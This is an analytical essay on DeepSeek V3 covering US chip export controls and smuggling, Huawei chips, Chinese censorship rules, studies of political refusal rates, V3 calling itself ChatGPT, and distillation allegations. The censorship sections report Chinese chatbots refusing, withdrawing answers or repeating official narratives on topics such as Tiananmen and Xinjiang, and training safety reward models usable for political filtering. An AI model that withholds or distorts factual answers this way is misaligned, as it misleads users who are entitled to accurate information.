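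Some of V3's engineering was designed to cope with the H800's slow links, especially the limit on how many servers each token can use and the custom communication code. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek aligned each design decision with its hardware constraints. But V3 was cheap to train mainly because of its mixture of experts, which adds traffic between chips and is therefore an odd response to slow links.

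Chip scarcity doesn't explain the origin of multi-head latent attention very well either. Liang said it began with a young researcher who studied how attention mechanisms had evolved and wanted to design an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work. The method saves memory for anyone who serves a large model, with or without a chip ban. DeepSeek had introduced both techniques by the time it released V2 in May 2024. That was after the controls began, so the timing doesn't rule out scarcity as a motive, and Liang did say in the same interview that DeepSeek studied new designs to get more from limited resources.

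He also estimated, almost two years after the controls began, that the best Chinese developers might need four times as much computing power as the best international ones. He thought weaker model design and training methods might double the computing they needed, and that it might double again because their models learned less from the same data. This estimate fits poorly with the view that the controls had pushed China ahead in efficiency. DeepSeek was trying to close the gap, so catching up with foreign methods may explain its work just as well as the chip shortage does.

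Another explanation is the company's background in finance. The policy researcher Gregory Allen told Congress that machine-learning trading firms routinely research unusual ways to make their data centres faster and more efficient, and that DeepSeek's methods show High-Flyer's influence. Amodei credited talented engineers. Lin and Heim point out that American companies also work on efficiency, and that if less computing power led to better ideas, small startups would be ahead of a company that had spent more than $500 million on chips.

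Liang has since said something closer to Villasenor's view. In a transcript of his May 2026 meeting with investors, translated by The Low Down, he said that American companies don't develop the skill of cutting costs "because they don't have to". He was describing DeepSeek's advantages to investors while trying to raise money from them. His reasoning would also apply to any company with a small budget, whether or not the US restricted its chips. Scarcity probably explains some of V3's communication engineering and may have made DeepSeek more focused on efficiency in general, but there is little evidence that the controls caused its main savings.

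### Whether DeepSeek used restricted chips

No evidence has emerged to contradict DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s. Amodei noted that Nvidia called DeepSeek's work fully compliant with the controls. The suspicion concerns DeepSeek's other chips, which SemiAnalysis estimated included about 10,000 H100s. The US had barred exports of the H100 to China since its release, so Amodei reasoned that any DeepSeek had there must have been smuggled. DeepSeek could have used them for the experiments behind V3.

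Liang's comments to investors in 2026 cast more doubt on that estimate. According to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, most of DeepSeek's hardware had arrived only in the previous two months. Since the total was about 20,000 "H-equivalents", DeepSeek would have had fewer than 10,000 at the start of the year, though High-Flyer may own more.

Smuggling of chips to China in general is no longer seriously disputed. Nvidia had long denied it, but on 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). A day later, SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) put the scale at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips.

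Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them. A server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's data, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan to China as Taiwan does. That ratio proves little by itself, because ordinary servers take the same routes legally. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade is worth at least about $11 billion in 2026.

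But a high price doesn't prove that a shipment was illegal. By 2026 the US had opened the H200 to licensing for China, so some of these servers may have held licensed chips. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also draws on private sources that outsiders can't check.

If the 1.5-gigawatt figure is roughly right, it counts against Amodei's argument that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to smuggle. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for 750,000 to a million chips. The trade was visible in customs data but nobody stopped it, so these were not the "well-enforced" controls Amodei argued for.

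None of this shows that V3 was trained on smuggled chips. Its 2,048 chips would have drawn about 3 megawatts, one five-hundredth of SemiAnalysis's total. A run that small would have been hard to prevent under almost any version of the export rules.

### What happens to the savings

After training became cheaper, DeepSeek spent more on infrastructure and built a larger model, V4, rather than buying fewer chips. Allen told Congress there was some merit in saying the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but that it was wrong to conclude from DeepSeek that advanced AI does not need huge numbers of chips.

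Liang's account to investors supports this. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he said, according to the minutes that Zhang saw, and he traced the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and said it got comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. The largest models had about 800 billion active parameters, he said, compared with tens of billions for China's most advanced ones.

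This strongly supports the view that efficiency does not replace chips, because it comes from the company best known for efficiency. It is weaker evidence about the export controls, because Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding on computing, and that Chinese companies invest less in AI than American ones. He had said in 2024 that money was not the problem, but by 2026 it was at least part of the problem, and lifting the controls would not have closed the gap.

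Efficiency gains reduce the number of chips needed to reach a fixed level of ability. A Chinese company that wants a model as good as V3 needs fewer chips every year, so the controls can only delay it. Amodei and Heim accept this, but they dispute that companies or governments are competing to reach a fixed level.

### Licensing reversals and Huawei

US policy after V3 did not follow either side's advice for long. Lin and Heim wanted to restrict the H20 because its fast memory suits it to running reasoning models, and in April 2025 the government did. It reversed course that summer and in December went further, offering licences for the H200, a better training chip than the H800 it had barred in 2023. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has full-speed links between chips. The Cipher Brief described the revenue-sharing policy as a way for the White House to hedge its bets, and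 reported critics' worry that American companies could end up financing Chinese AI meant to replace their own. Because of these changes, the Chinese models of 2026 are not a clean test of a strict ban.

Huang's argument depends on whether China can replace Nvidia. In early 2025 the evidence was against him. Amodei did not expect Chinese chips to compete soon, and RAND said DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for V3 because Chinese chips were lower in quality, in shorter supply and supported by weaker software.

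The gap has since narrowed. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that a DeepSeek model had been refined on Huawei's chips, though Chinese chipmakers still struggled with training, which is much more complex than running a finished model. According to the minutes of Liang's meeting, Huawei's newest system, the 950 SuperPod, is comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

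If that works, Huang will have been right that the controls could not keep Chinese AI on American hardware, though more than four years will have passed since the first rule. According to the minutes, Huawei is constrained more by its production capacity than by its technology. If so, the separate American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which RAND thought were holding Huawei back, may matter more than any limit on Nvidia's sales.

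### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Villasenor pointed out in January 2025 that a company doesn't need to possess a chip to use it. Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and the export rules mostly covered physical shipments. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions.

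A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported delays at two Chinese companies, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Moonshot AI usually leaves six months between major releases and expected that gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

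Only Z.ai's delay had already happened, and the new rule had been in force too briefly to explain much of it. One of the sources attributed the delay partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, which restrict access to their models' answers, not to chips. The effects of the chip rule were still forecasts. According to the same source, the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The longer interval forecast for Moonshot assumed a complete loss of access.

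Moonshot's forecast, if it comes true, will be better evidence about the controls than V3 was, because it concerns a company losing computing power it currently uses, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it already had. Z.ai's response so far supports both sides of the argument. In late November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model with a new design that it says matches models of two to three trillion parameters. This is the kind of adaptation Villasenor predicted, but Z.ai still intends to train the larger model.

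## Censored answers and the claim to be ChatGPT

Chinese rules limit what DeepSeek's chatbot may tell people. When asked about a sensitive subject, a Chinese chatbot may refuse to answer, withdraw an answer that has already started to appear, or give the government's position.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. The Chinese models tended to refuse most often on democratic movements, including the 1989 Tiananmen protests and killings. Ethnic issues, including the mass detentions in Xinjiang, came next, according to the study's supporting information. Taiwan ranked lower. The government's position that the island is part of China is well publicised, so a chatbot has an approved answer to give. Pan and Xu classed a general question about Taiwan as less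 sensitive, but not a question about its independence movement.

Some of the censorship was hard to predict. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to certain questions by suggesting a change of subject and erasing the whole conversation. A Chinese model that Pan and Xu do not name left the Great Firewall out of an account of internet censorship and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".

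### The 2023 rule

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a research institute in Central Europe. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data security.

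As with social media, the government leaves companies to do the censoring and then checks their work. The measures require companies to use lawful training data and to prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. In the regulator's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, the AI company Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources", while companies including 360 improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive text.

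### What stays in the downloaded model

Because V3 is an open-weight model, it matters whether the company censored answers through training or with a filter. Anything the model learned in training is stored in its parameters, so people who download them get it too. A filter is separate software on the company's servers and isn't part of the download.

Training data can censor a model without its developer intending it. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed much of the Chinese-language text about protests that models could have learned from. Government positions also appear in widely used training data, which could affect American models too. Fortune (2026) reported on a *Nature* paper that looked for Chinese media in CulturaX, an open training dataset. The findings suggest that China's control of information influences Western models, though they don't show that Beijing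 deliberately manipulated them.

A company can also train a model directly to refuse. For R1, Guo and colleagues assembled 106,000 prompts, each with an answer labelled safe or unsafe under a set of guidelines, and trained a second model to make the same judgement. Its ratings formed part of the reward in R1's reinforcement learning. The same method would work for any subject the guidelines covered, including politics.

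Guo and colleagues rate the safety of R1 on its own as moderate, but rate it much higher when R1 is combined with a "risk control system", a filter outside the model. In DeepSeek's app, a filter can stop a question before it reaches the model or remove an answer from the screen. A company that runs V3 on its own servers won't see those deletions, but V3 will still give the refusals and official positions it learned in training.

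Censored answers extend a Chinese rule to people outside China. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies building products on Chinese models could unknowingly spread the censorship.

### How often DeepSeek's models censor

The main tests used later DeepSeek models or did not specify the version. Pan and Xu list the DeepSeek model they tested only as "DeepSeek", 2025, so it could be V3 or R1. They normally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and in English, but tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

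In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. The other Chinese models, all from 2023, ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan. GPT-4o refused 0% of the time, and it is the fairest comparison because it is the only non-Chinese model in the study that also dates from 2025.

DeepSeek also had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Refusals do not appear to count as inaccurate, since BaiChuan refused 60% of the time but had an inaccuracy rate of only 8%. DeepSeek therefore refused or gave a completely inaccurate answer 58% of the time if the 22% is a share of all its responses, or about 50% if it is a share only of the questions it answered. Not all of the errors are censorship, because models also make things up about people they know little about. That could explain why one Chinese model described Liu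 Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu checked whether Chinese training text or weaker technology, rather than the law, could explain the refusals. The Chinese models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models, which suggests that training text was not the whole cause. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as the Politburo and the law against domestic violence. Weaker technology should have made them do about as badly on those. DeepSeek's answers, when it gave them, averaged about 590 characters on the less sensitive questions and about 400 across all 145.

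Both results are consistent with companies complying with the rule, but the study is observational and can't prove that the rule caused the refusals. ChatGLM, released before the rule took effect, refused least often of the Chinese models, but its academic origins might explain the low rate just as well. The study may also understate how much censorship users of DeepSeek's app see, because Pan and Xu tested the models through APIs.

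The US government has tested a closer relative of V3. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared V3.1, R1 and R1's May 2025 update, R1-0528, with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The percentages were small. V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

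CAISI is not a neutral tester. In the announcement, the commerce secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But its results are consistent with the academic study. The 12% is much lower than Pan and Xu's figures because CAISI counted only agreement with official talking points. A model that refused every question would presumably score close to zero.

R1-0528 scored worse in a later CAISI test, but that test used a different, larger set of questions, so the score can't be compared with the September results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) found that R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when tested in Chinese, and called it the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. SpeechMap, a project that tests which subjects models will discuss, put 50 questions to several Chinese models, including R1-0528, in English,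 Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. China Media Project (2025) reported that the models' bias towards the state was stronger in Chinese than in the other languages.

### Why V3 called itself ChatGPT

Soon after V3's release, users noticed that it sometimes misidentified itself. Neowin reported that when asked what model it was, V3 answered "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture". On 27 December 2024, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer posted the results of eight attempts, in which V3 answered that it was ChatGPT five times and DeepSeek-V3 three times. With only eight answers, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is wide, from roughly 25% to 90%.

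The error follows from how language models work. At each step, the model computes

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Nothing in this process looks up which model is running. If the probability of "ChatGPT" after "I am" is 0.6 and that of "DeepSeek" is 0.4, repeated questions will produce a mixture much like Beyer's.

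V3 could not have learned its own name from pretraining text written before it existed. But that text could contain many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself, and many of those would have named ChatGPT, which had been famous for two years. Developers usually correct this by training the model on examples that give the right name, or by placing an instruction before every conversation. V3 got its name right three times out of eight, so DeepSeek had probably done some of this, but not enough.

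The ChatGPT text could have got into V3's training data by accident or on purpose. DeepSeek could have collected ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, along with other web text, or it could have put questions to OpenAI's models and trained V3 on the answers. TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* treated the model's claim to be ChatGPT as sufficient proof of copying.

DeepSeek-V3's claim to be ChatGPT doesn't show that it was copied from ChatGPT, because many models make the same mistake. *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, an informal survey of 102 models, found that 36 of them claimed to be a different model at least once. Asked in Chinese, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that it was ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. Google's Gemini-Pro has claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin, the Chinese name for Ernie. A question in Chinese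 probably leads a model towards names common on the Chinese web, which is a much more plausible explanation than Google copying Baidu.

The survey gives a rough idea of how much the wrong name should count. Suppose that models trained on a rival's answers always give a wrong name at least once, and that other models do so at the survey's overall rate. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong name} \mid \text{distilled})}{P(\text{wrong name} \mid \text{not distilled})} = \frac{1}{36/102} \approx 2.8,$$

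so a wrong name would multiply the odds of distillation by a little under three. The true factor could be higher, because some of the 36 may themselves be distilled models, and because V3 gave the wrong name in most of Beyer's attempts rather than just once. It could also be lower, since a company copying a rival on purpose can search the answers for the rival's name and delete it.

The name ChatGPT is also weak evidence of copying. *STEMMA* (2026), a test of how consistently models identify themselves, found that models claiming the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Those are the companies a competitor would most want to copy, but their chatbots are also the ones people write about most.

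Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 has reportedly called itself Claude, but either distillation or stray web text could produce that answer. The evidence is better for its successor, GLM-5.3. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), three AI models tried to identify who or what had written a text, and all three attributed almost all of GLM-5.3's writing to Claude. The paper also cites Anthropic's report of a 17-day campaign by Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, to extract answers from Claude in June and July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out in August. A consistent similarity in style, together with account records from just before the release, makes a much stronger case for distillation than a wrong name does. No comparable evidence about V3 is public.

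### The distillation allegations

OpenAI's suspicions in January 2025 concerned R1, not V3. According to Scientific American, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek again in 2026.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's share was a little over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, and targeted Claude's reasoning, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method in general but objects that these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. If the accusation is true, DeepSeek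 was willing to train on a competitor's answers without permission, but answers from Claude would not explain why V3 called itself ChatGPT in 2024.

DeepSeek responded to the suspicions about R1 during *Nature*'s peer review, telling the referees that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In a passage from the paper's supplement, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek said it had trained V3-Base, the pretrained model underneath both V3 and R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. DeepSeek added that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. It denied having included OpenAI's output on purpose in the final phase of pretraining.

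This would explain why V3 calls itself ChatGPT, but it is also an admission that V3 learned something from OpenAI's models, if only by accident. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because DeepSeek has not released the training data. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, partly because DeepSeek did not make clear whether it crawled the web itself or used existing datasets.

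Neither denial covers the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3, where a competitor's answers would be especially useful. One covers R1's reasoning examples, and the other covers the pretraining of V3-Base. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the 1.5 million fine-tuning examples. DeepSeek generated the reasoning answers with a model from the R1 series and most of the others with its earlier model V2.5, then had people check them. By that account, OpenAI's models were not a direct source, though V3 could have learned to call itself ChatGPT from V2.5's answers.

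Two outside researchers found the reply about R1 fairly persuasive. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But he thought the results of other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1's training showed that the method probably worked well enough without such examples.

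### What distillation would change about the cost

Proof of distillation would not change the $5.576 million training cost, because training takes the same computation whoever wrote the text. Even if DeepSeek had bought all 1.5 million fine-tuning examples from OpenAI's o1, at 1,000 tokens each and o1's list price of $60 per million output tokens, they would have cost $90,000, less than 2% of that figure.

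Proof that V3 was trained on answers from an OpenAI model would, however, mean that the $5.6 million figure leaves out OpenAI's spending on that model, as well as DeepSeek's own experiments and salaries. The figure would then show how cheaply a company can catch up by learning from a leader's model, but it would be weaker evidence of what it costs to reach the same level independently.

How much weaker depends on where DeepSeek used the copied answers. V3's saving over Llama 3.1 405B came from having fewer active parameters, which distillation does not affect. Its scores are more likely to depend on the copied answers, especially in mathematics, where V3 learned from a model in the R1 series. If that model had learned its reasoning from OpenAI, part of V3's quality would depend on OpenAI's research. This is the possibility DeepSeek denied most directly, and the attempts to reproduce R1 give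 its denial some independent support.
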